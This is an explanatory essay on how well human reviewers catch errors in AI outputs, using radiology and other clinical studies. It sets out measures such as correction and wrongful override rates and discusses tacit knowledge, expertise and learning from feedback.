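# Tacit knowledge and the human review of AI outputs: why experience helps people catch model errors, and where it fails

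## Human review of model outputs and how to measure it

In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks an AI model's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. This is a common safeguard where mistakes would have serious consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. Its examples include the right to human intervention in European data protection law and the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. How well this safeguard works depends on what the reviewer knows. Much of that knowledge is hard to put into words, which makes it hard to teach and to test for.

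From November 2023 to April 2024, some radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, worked with a model (a program that has learned from past examples how to turn an input into an output) that drafted X-ray reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model took the new image, an earlier image for comparison and a few clinical details, such as the reason for the examination, and produced a draft report, usually within about three seconds. The radiologist opened the draft in the ordinary reporting software, checked it against the image, edited it and signed it, much as a senior doctor goes over a trainee's report.

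The radiologists signed 11,980 reports that began as model drafts. They spent about 160 seconds on each, compared with 189 seconds before they had the model. Other radiologists graded 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. For a typical chest X-ray, the signing radiologists' edits came to 31% of the draft's word count, but an edit can reword a sentence without correcting an error. Comparing finished reports also cannot show how many drafts were wrong, or how many of those the radiologists corrected.

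That model was small and early, but newer tools divide the work the same way. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, radiologists paste a model's report into the hospital's software and edit it there. Imaging Technology News reports in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) that the company Aidoc is testing a tool that drafts reports on CT scans as well.

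### What the reviewer brings

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can write down and pass on as statements or rules. For example, a student can learn from a book that a collapsed lung shows as a thin line with no lung markings beyond it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. A radiologist uses it when they sense that something is off about an image before finding the abnormality.

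People tend to assume that both kinds grow with the years, and so that a senior person makes a better reviewer than a junior one. That may be true, but experience, meaning time or rank in a field, is different from skill, meaning measured accuracy. A person can have a lot of experience and still have limited skill at spotting a model's mistakes.

### Following and missing

Huang and colleagues also ran a silent test, in which software searched the drafts for collapsed lungs needing urgent attention, without alerting the doctors. Judging by the radiologists' own reports, there were 33 such cases. The software flagged 24 and missed nine, most of which the radiologist had described as small, suspected or uncertain. It also raised 22 flags on images in which the radiologist reported no collapsed lung.

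If doctors had relied on those flags, they could have followed a wrong suggestion, such as by treating a collapsed lung that was not there (a commission error), or missed something because the system did not flag it (an omission error). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* links both errors to the misuse of automation that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described in 1997.

Omissions are probably harder to guard against than wrong suggestions. A reviewer can see a wrong suggestion and disagree with it, but a fluent report gives no sign that something is missing. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that omissions are harder to detect than visible errors, and *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, explains that clinicians take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. Experimenters can measure this effect separately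 from the effect of wrong suggestions. In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than in a control condition with no software.

Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes an older definition, in which people use computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the output instead of looking for information themselves. Automation bias does not explain every error of either kind, however. A reviewer who approves a wrong output may not know enough to see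 the problem, and would have made the same mistake without the system.

### The measures

Six measures describe a review.

| Measure | Counted over | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate (e) | all outputs | share that are wrong |
| Catch rate | wrong outputs | share that the reviewer recognises as wrong |
| False alarm rate | right outputs | share that the reviewer flags as wrong |
| Correction rate (c) | wrong outputs | share that the reviewer replaces with a right answer |
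| Wrongful override rate (w) | right outputs | share that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer |
| Unaided accuracy | the same cases, with the output hidden | share that the person gets right alone |

The catch rate differs from the correction rate because a reviewer can catch an error and still let it through. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which some trainee radiologists put a breast image in the right diagnostic category even though the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. So c can never be higher than the catch rate, and it may be much lower. Similarly, w can never be higher than the false alarm rate and may be lower, because a reviewer who flags a right output may look again and leave it alone, which takes time but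 doesn't reduce accuracy.

A reviewer's catch rate means little without their false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged every output would catch every error. Both measures come from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use them to score tests of how well job candidates check an AI's work. They count a corrected error as a hit and a changed true statement as a false alarm because, they argue, scoring hits alone would reward suspicion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight in general. Its preconditions for success include that the overseer has access to the signs of a problem and can notice them and tell them apart. If experience helps, it most likely does so by improving that ability.

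Papers define "hit" and "false alarm" differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting right advice and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice, so a high false alarm rate means the reviewer is too trusting. In Peh and colleagues' scheme, it means the reviewer is too suspicious.

Conclusions about human review can be badly wrong without a baseline of unaided accuracy. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations in which it showed them a wrong suggestion. That 57% can't be read as the commission error rate, because doctors also matched the AI's wrong answer in 19 of the 47 consultations in which the researchers generated the suggestion but hid it. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from doctors and the model getting the same cases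 wrong, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The baseline is also needed to tell whether there is complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either alone.

Most experimenters obtain the baseline by asking people to decide first and then letting them revise after seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The design allows clean measurement, but a radiologist who opens a finished draft doesn't make an independent decision first.

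### Why overall accuracy hides the catch rate

The table omits the measure that researchers report most often, the accuracy of the final decisions. Of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, 16 used it, but it cannot show whether people were right to rely on the AI when they did.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. If a reviewer approves everything unread, accuracy stays at 95%. If a reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 98%. Fixing errors is the reason for having a reviewer, but fixing 60% of them adds only three points because the other 950 outputs were already right.

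Overall accuracy can also stay the same, or even rise, while reviewers get worse at catching the model's errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people various kinds of AI help with fact-checking. Some kinds helped most when the model was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was no higher than before. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested another form of assistance and found that overall accuracy rose even though accuracy fell on the items the model got wrong.

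### The net effect of review

What review does to accuracy depends on three of the measures. A share e of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer puts right a share c of those, which adds e·c to accuracy. The remaining share, 1 − e, is right, and the reviewer spoils a share w of those, which takes away (1 − e)·w. The change in accuracy is therefore

e·c − (1 − e)·w

Of the same 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, so e is 5%. A reviewer with c = 60% and w = 2% fixes 30 outputs and spoils 19. Accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.1%, a modest gain for someone who corrects more than half of all errors. With the same w but a c of 20%, the reviewer fixes 10 outputs and still spoils 19. Accuracy falls to 94.1%, and the organisation would have done better to skip the review. At this e and w, review improves accuracy only if c is above 38%.

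It is tempting to leave w out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers always produce the correct label, a deliberate simplification that lets its authors concentrate on which cases to send for review. With c at 100% and w at zero, review can only help. Real reviewers are some way from this. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet for early signs of cancer disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended up wrong in 16% of cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the model's recommendation 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. (Some of the other 71 may be cases in which the model was wrong too, so they do not all count towards w.)

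A mammography experiment allows the whole calculation on real readings. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists go over first readings of 220 women's mammograms and confirm, dismiss or add marks. The first reader was an AI in about half the cases and another radiologist in the rest, so the pooled counts describe the checking of first readings in general. Of 1,760 first readings, one for each breast and each second reader, 446 were wrong, and the second readers corrected 213 of them. Of the 1,314 that were right, they spoiled 68. That makes e about 25%, c about 48% and w about 5%, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 82.9%. (The paper has a "correction rate" of its own, between 13.6% and 19.1%, but it does not use the number of wrong first readings as its denominator.)

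The formula treats all errors as equal, but in medicine they are not. Nearly all of the net gain came from dismissing suspicious marks on healthy breasts, where the second readers removed 193 mistakes and introduced 55. They found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked, for a net gain of seven. The first readings were also wrong unusually often, partly because the researchers had included a high proportion of cancers in the sample. Review raises accuracy only while e is greater than w/(c + w). If the second readers kept the same c and w, they would start to lower accuracy once the first reader's error rate fell below about 10%.

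Sossavi and colleagues could count all this because they had biopsy results and two years of follow-up to say who had cancer. Few workplaces have anything comparable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a single human label for each output generally isn't enough to determine a model's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are. An organisation that records only its reviewers' decisions can measure how often they overrule the model, but not how often they were right to do so.

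Experience can affect accuracy through both c and w. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, a one-point rise in w cancels out a 19-point rise in c. An experienced reviewer who catches many more errors than a novice, but is also slightly too ready to overrule the model, may therefore be no more accurate overall. The research on reliance is of limited help here, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers. Studies still need to establish whether experience raises c without raising w, and whether any such advantage lasts as models improve and their errors become rarer.

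## What tacit knowledge consists of

If experience raises a reviewer's correction rate, it probably does so partly through things the reviewer has learned but never had to spell out. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this tacit knowledge. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and returned to it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say how.

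### From the cues to the whole

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) distinguishes focal awareness of the thing a person is attending to from subsidiary awareness of the cues that make it recognisable. We attend from the cues to the thing. We cannot inspect some cues, such as the tiny contractions of the eye muscles. Others lie at the edge of vision, where we could look at them but don't, and they still affect what we see. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger towards you, it seems to swell, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady.

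People acquire this ability through practice. Polanyi mentions medical students, who struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A teacher can show them cases, but they must find the pattern themselves, and afterwards they can't describe it any better than the teacher could. Polanyi also cites experiments from around 1950 by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for several years before confirming it in 1960.

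Polanyi saw tacit and explicit knowledge as connected rather than separate. Someone who learns to drive from a manual gradually stops thinking about the text as its instructions become part of the skill. People also need tacit knowledge to use explicit rules. For example, the textbook sign of a collapsed lung helps only someone who can already see where the lung markings stop on an X-ray.

### Knowing how and knowing that

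The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier reached a related view by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a truth and then applying it. He imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player could memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he might not see which maxim suited the position or how to apply it.

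Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule. People can consider rules well or badly, since they can pick one that doesn't fit the case. To do it well, they would first have to consider a further rule about which rules to pick, and before that another, so no intelligent act could ever begin. Since people do act intelligently, he concluded that knowing how to do something can't consist of knowing that certain things are true.

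Ryle also argued that knowing a fact depends on knowing how to use it. If someone can recite a list of road distances but can't criticise someone else's false estimate, Ryle would deny that they still know the distances. Criticising a false estimate is close to what a reviewer does with a model's output.

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in their paper *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their reply to the regress. An act draws on know-how only if it is intentional, as when a clown tumbles on purpose rather than tripping out of clumsiness. A truth can guide someone's actions without their intending to consider it, as when a driver brakes at a red light. Considering it then takes no further know-how, so the regress stops.

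One theory holds that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that you could swim that way yourself. The argument for it rests partly on grammar. "She knows how to swim" has the same form as "she knows where to find a newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is clearly knowledge of a fact. Critics object that an instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "You could swim that way too." The beginner then knows the fact but might still be unable to swim. Defenders of the theory answer that a swimmer has to grasp the fact in a practical way, one that can guide movement. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. One defender, Carlotta Pavese, has tried to make it clearer by comparing such a grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the machine can already carry out.

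The dispute is still open. Some philosophers have revived the regress by pointing out that an act, such as remembering to check a car's blind spot, can be intelligent without being intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle was denying that people must consider truths to act intelligently, so a theory about truths that people hold without considering them may not address his claim.

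This debate matters less for review than one might expect, because both sides accept that a person can learn all the right sentences and still fail at the task. Neither side gives an organisation reason to think that a handbook alone will make a novice into a good checker. The debate does affect how to treat an objection that the reviewer can't explain. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, hold that a wine taster knows that a wine is a Bordeaux through his skill at tasting. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could know that a draft is wrong before being able to say why, and Ryle's view doesn't rule this out. If a hospital let reviewers overrule a model only when they could write down their reasons, it would lose some correct objections but also avoid some false alarms, and it would have to measure both to learn which effect is larger.

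### Why knowledge goes unstated

The sociologist Harry Collins was interested in how tacit knowledge passes between people. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all learned something crucial through personal contact, and go-betweens who had never built a working laser were no help.

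In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one reason the laser failed to work. It needed a large, heavy capacitor (a component that stores electric charge) connected to its top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting lead so long that its inductance, its tendency to resist rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

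This knowledge was tacit, but it could be stated, because "Keep the lead short" works as a written instruction. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins admits that his earlier work conflated different kinds of tacit knowledge, and he now distinguishes three.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unstated because someone may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of the laser builders' knowledge was like this. A radiologist might know that one ward's portable X-ray machine leaves a streak that the model tends to report as a collapsed lung. They could explain this to a new colleague in one sentence but may never think to do it.

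Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to a person's body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A reviewer's trained eye is probably knowledge of this kind. An experienced radiologist can recognize a faint line as the edge of a collapsed lung, where a beginner sees a fold of skin or nothing.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part in the community's life. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. A radiologist makes a comparable judgement about how strongly they can word a doubtful finding before the surgeons at that hospital will take it as a reason to operate.

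The three usually occur together, and Collins thinks they feel the same to the person who encounters them. A reviewer who senses that a draft is wrong but can't say why may therefore be relying on a trained eye or on a simple fact that nobody has asked about.

### Can it be put into words?

When people can't state their own tacit knowledge, someone else often can. Polanyi, for example, explains that a cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. Few cyclists know this formula, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it, so putting knowledge into words is different from passing on the ability.

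Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks collective knowledge will stay tacit as far as anyone can foresee, though he does not rule out a future science that explains it. Even Ryle allowed that people can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He called the rules people extract this way "banisters for toddlers" because he thought they were useful mainly to learners.

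Researchers have long tried to collect tacit knowledge by asking experts to put it into words. In a semi-structured interview, they ask an expert prepared questions and follow up on the answers. In a think-aloud session, the expert does the task while saying what comes to mind. The researchers then turn the material into something others can use, such as a decision tree or if-then rules. These methods take a lot of work and capture only what the expert can say. Ryle pointed out that giving advice requires its own abilities, including abstraction and expression, so a good practitioner may be a poor informant. Thinking aloud may also disrupt the skill. Polanyi observed that a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. An expert looking at an X-ray, however, may be less easily disrupted.

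Watching an expert sometimes works better than asking one. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in 1985, its engineers could not get the machine to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the team had a prototype that reproduced the movement.

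### Language models as explainers of expert practice

A language model can make it easier to learn from what experts do, if there are records of it. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to children's mistakes and condensed the answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. They had also collected 700 real tutoring exchanges that each ended in a mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each one.

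Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, a model already old by 2026, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process, which it listed as eight steps. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, randomly assigned them different guidance and asked each to reply to five children's mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared each score with that of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

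| Guidance the novices received | Average points behind the experts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Three steps from the interviews with experts | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Model's steps, written without the exchanges | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

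Novices given the unrestricted guidance scored about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points higher than novices given the experts' own three steps. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. It scored 0.25 points higher with the unrestricted guidance than with the experts' steps, and 0.72 points higher than with no guidance.

The paper's title suggests more than its results show. Most of the advantage that novices with the model's guidance had over those with the experts' steps was in caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guidance may have helped with caring because its second step is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and its last is to end with encouragement. In the experts' framework, encouragement is only one option in a long list. The format seems to matter too, since the model's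 guidance lost its advantage when it had to fit into three steps. Length alone can't explain the advantage, because the version written without the exchanges had nine steps and helped no more than the experts' three.

Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general advice on correcting students, taken from two college websites. Its replies scored about as well overall as with the guidance from the exchanges, but 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. So the exchanges seem to have contributed something specific to teaching mathematics, at least when a model followed the guidance. The scores deserve some caution, because when eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness.

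Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi, but the knowledge that made the difference looks mostly relational in Collins's sense. Any expert could tell a novice to start with "good try", and the novice could follow that advice within minutes. People don't acquire a trained eye that way. Collective knowledge probably played a part too, because what counts as a caring reply depends on how a community thinks adults should talk to children. But the participants were all US residents and presumably already had most of that knowledge. The experiment also does not show whether such guidance helps people find errors, since every exchange ended in a mistake that the researchers had already identified. A hospital could test this with its own records of how experienced radiologists edited a model's drafts.

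### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as recognising an object or judging whether an argument is convincing. Programmers traditionally had to write down every step a computer was to follow, so work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, was much easier to automate. If computers could still do only what programmers had spelled out, they would lack a reviewer's tacit knowledge, and human review would have a lasting advantage.

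Autor already saw that machine learning offered a way around the problem. To build a model that reads X-rays, developers collect many images labeled with the correct findings, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those findings. The developers don't have to write down what a collapsed lung looks like. The model depends on regularities that nobody wrote down and that its developers can't easily list. Medical students also learn more from cases than from descriptions. Collins would not say that the model has acquired knowledge, because machines don't share people's social life. But someone deciding whether to sign a draft needs to know whether it is right.

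Being tacit therefore doesn't by itself put knowledge out of a machine's reach. Language models' command of idiom and tone suggests that this is true even of collective knowledge. A model is more likely to lack information that left no trace in its training data or input, such as the fact that a streak on an image comes from the portable machine the ward bought last month. Facts like that are often easy to put into words. A trained eye is much harder to describe, but a model can learn something similar from the many labelled images available.

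A reviewer who has learned from the same kinds of cases as the model may also make the same mistakes. That would fit the simulated consultations in which doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, even when the researchers had hidden the AI's diagnosis from them. How much a reviewer can add probably depends more on whether they learned from something the model never had than on whether they can explain what they know.

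## How repetition and feedback build expertise

Reviewers, like models, develop their skill from many cases. In psychologists' account, someone who repeatedly sees the same kind of case begins to group features that occur together into a single unit in memory, called a chunk. When those features appear again, the person quickly recognises them as a whole and recalls the response they have learned.

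### What chess players remember

Much of the evidence comes from chess, where tournament ratings give an objective measure of skill. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for about five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and then tried to recreate the position on an empty one. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

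The results with random boards show that masters don't simply have better memories. Chase and Simon assumed that everyone can hold only about five chunks in mind at once, so a player who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The players' timing fits this idea. They put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and pieces within a burst tended to belong together, for example because one defended another. The master also wasn't just remembering famous games. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions, but he placed pieces almost as accurately in the other five (79% correct) as in those four (83%).

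The finding came from only three players, but later experiments have mostly supported it. Strong players still have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Players also find mirror images of positions harder to recall, which suggests that they store particular pieces on particular squares. This kind of skill depends closely on the regularities a person has learned from, and it can shrink or disappear when those regularities change.

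### From recognition to action

Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that chess masters may know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire. They adopt Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

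Klein had seen this in the 1980s, when he studied the commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to weigh up two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, and a plan came to mind with it. They then imagined carrying out the plan in that building, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't make the first one work. So the fast recognition is followed by a slower check, which an expert might skip when tired or rushed.

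The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, described five stages of expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice follows rules that need no judgement, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer chooses a goal and decides which cues matter for it. A proficient performer sees what matters at a glance but still has to work out what to do, while an expert usually sees that immediately too. The model became popular in nursing after Patricia Benner applied it to nurses' careers.

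The main criticism of the model is that there is little evidence that people pass through five distinct stages. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy also argue that it underrates the role of deliberate thinking in expert performance. Chess masters still calculate, and Klein's commanders still tested their plans. The model describes what having a skill is like but, unlike chunking, doesn't offer a mechanism that experimenters can test. People using the model may also be tempted to infer someone's stage from their years of service, even though many people stop improving long before they become experts.

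### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that people keep improving only with the right kind of practice. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists at a music academy to estimate how many hours they had practised. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600.

Ericsson called this deliberate practice, and he came to define it strictly. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) set out four criteria: a qualified teacher works with one learner, the teacher sets a goal the learner can picture, the teacher provides an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and the learner makes repeated attempts, correcting each one. They call solitary work towards a goal without regular guidance from a teacher "purposeful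 practice". They call simply doing the activity, which in a profession means doing the job, "naïve practice".

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people to estimate how much practice matters. It defined practice more broadly, to include any structured activity designed to improve performance. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gave slightly different figures, following a published correction.

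| Domain | Variance in performance explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All domains | 12% | 14% |

These percentages are squared correlations. In games, for example, the correlation between practice and performance was originally 0.51, which squares to 0.26, so differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how well people played. The percentages describe differences between people, so they don't measure how much any one person would improve by practising.

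The figure for professions is the most relevant to reviewers but the least certain. It comes from seven correlations and 321 people, and the average correlation of 0.05 was not statistically different from zero. Professionals in the same field have also usually had similar training, which makes any effect of practice harder to detect. Practice may also matter more when a task is predictable. Macnamara et al. found that practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, but 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

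Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. Some had instead counted lectures, team training or hours spent watching sport on television. When they kept only studies of deliberate or purposeful practice with an objective or repeatable measure of performance, 14 correlations remained, and practice explained 29% of the variance. They raised this to 61% by correcting for measurement error, since people can't recall decades of practice precisely. That correction depends heavily on their estimate of how unreliable those memories are.

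Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson's definition has shifted. He sometimes required a teacher and sometimes didn't, and in an earlier reply he rejected studies he had once cited to support his view, including some of his own. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't show that the excluded studies measured the right thing. Neither side has good evidence about professions, because no study of professions met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria.

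For human review, the distinction between practising to improve and just continuing to do a task is probably more useful than any of the percentages. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which older expert pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but played no better. They attribute this to the older pianists having practised mostly to maintain their level after graduating. Ageing may also have cancelled out some gains. Someone who approves model outputs all day is doing their job, which Ericsson calls naïve practice, however many outputs they get through.

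### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked. They came to agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

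Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who recognised that babies were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. An infected baby shows signs of illness, and the nurse soon finds out whether the suspicion was right. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers used the cues to create a training programme for new nurses.

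Stock picking lacks the regular patterns that people need to build expertise. If public information could predict that a share would rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Long-range political forecasting has the same problem. In a study lasting many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than people who only read newspapers. Stock pickers and forecasters can be intelligent and hard-working and still have nothing reliable to learn from, and those who succeed by luck are likely to mistake it for skill.

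An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bets still win more often over time. Conditions can also differ between tasks within one profession, so a person may be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. For example, an auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a radiologist may be excellent at reading X-rays but poor at judging when to overrule a model, because that is a different task with its own cues and feedback.

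### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where people get plenty of accurate feedback about their judgements, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true, but he was infecting the patients himself by carrying typhoid from one to the next on his hands.

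Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they have learned. They call the environment kind if the two match, apart from random noise. The two can differ because some outcomes never reach the learner. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores can't discover how those with low scores would have done. The situation can also change without the learner noticing, as when a local university lowers its admission standards and the manager keeps judging its graduates by the old ones. The manager's own actions can also affect the outcome. If the manager gives new employees the best mentors and they do well as a result, the test seems to have predicted their success.

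Even immediate feedback may not help if people's own decisions affect what they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. The researchers told them that an AI had classified every patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The labels were wrong, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw immediately whether each patient recovered, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. On a scale where the right answer was 50 for both groups, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

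At those treatment rates, about 65% of the highly sensitive patients would recover and about 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. A doctor who looked only at who recovered would think the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In a second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 doctors in that experiment still rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

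Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and may reasonably have assumed that somebody had already tested the AI. In a real hospital, they would have had other evidence. The team had found the same pattern among lay people in an earlier study that didn't present the labels as coming from an AI, so the problem isn't limited to AI. Still, the doctors received faster and clearer feedback than most reviewers get, and most of them did not use it to correct the labels.

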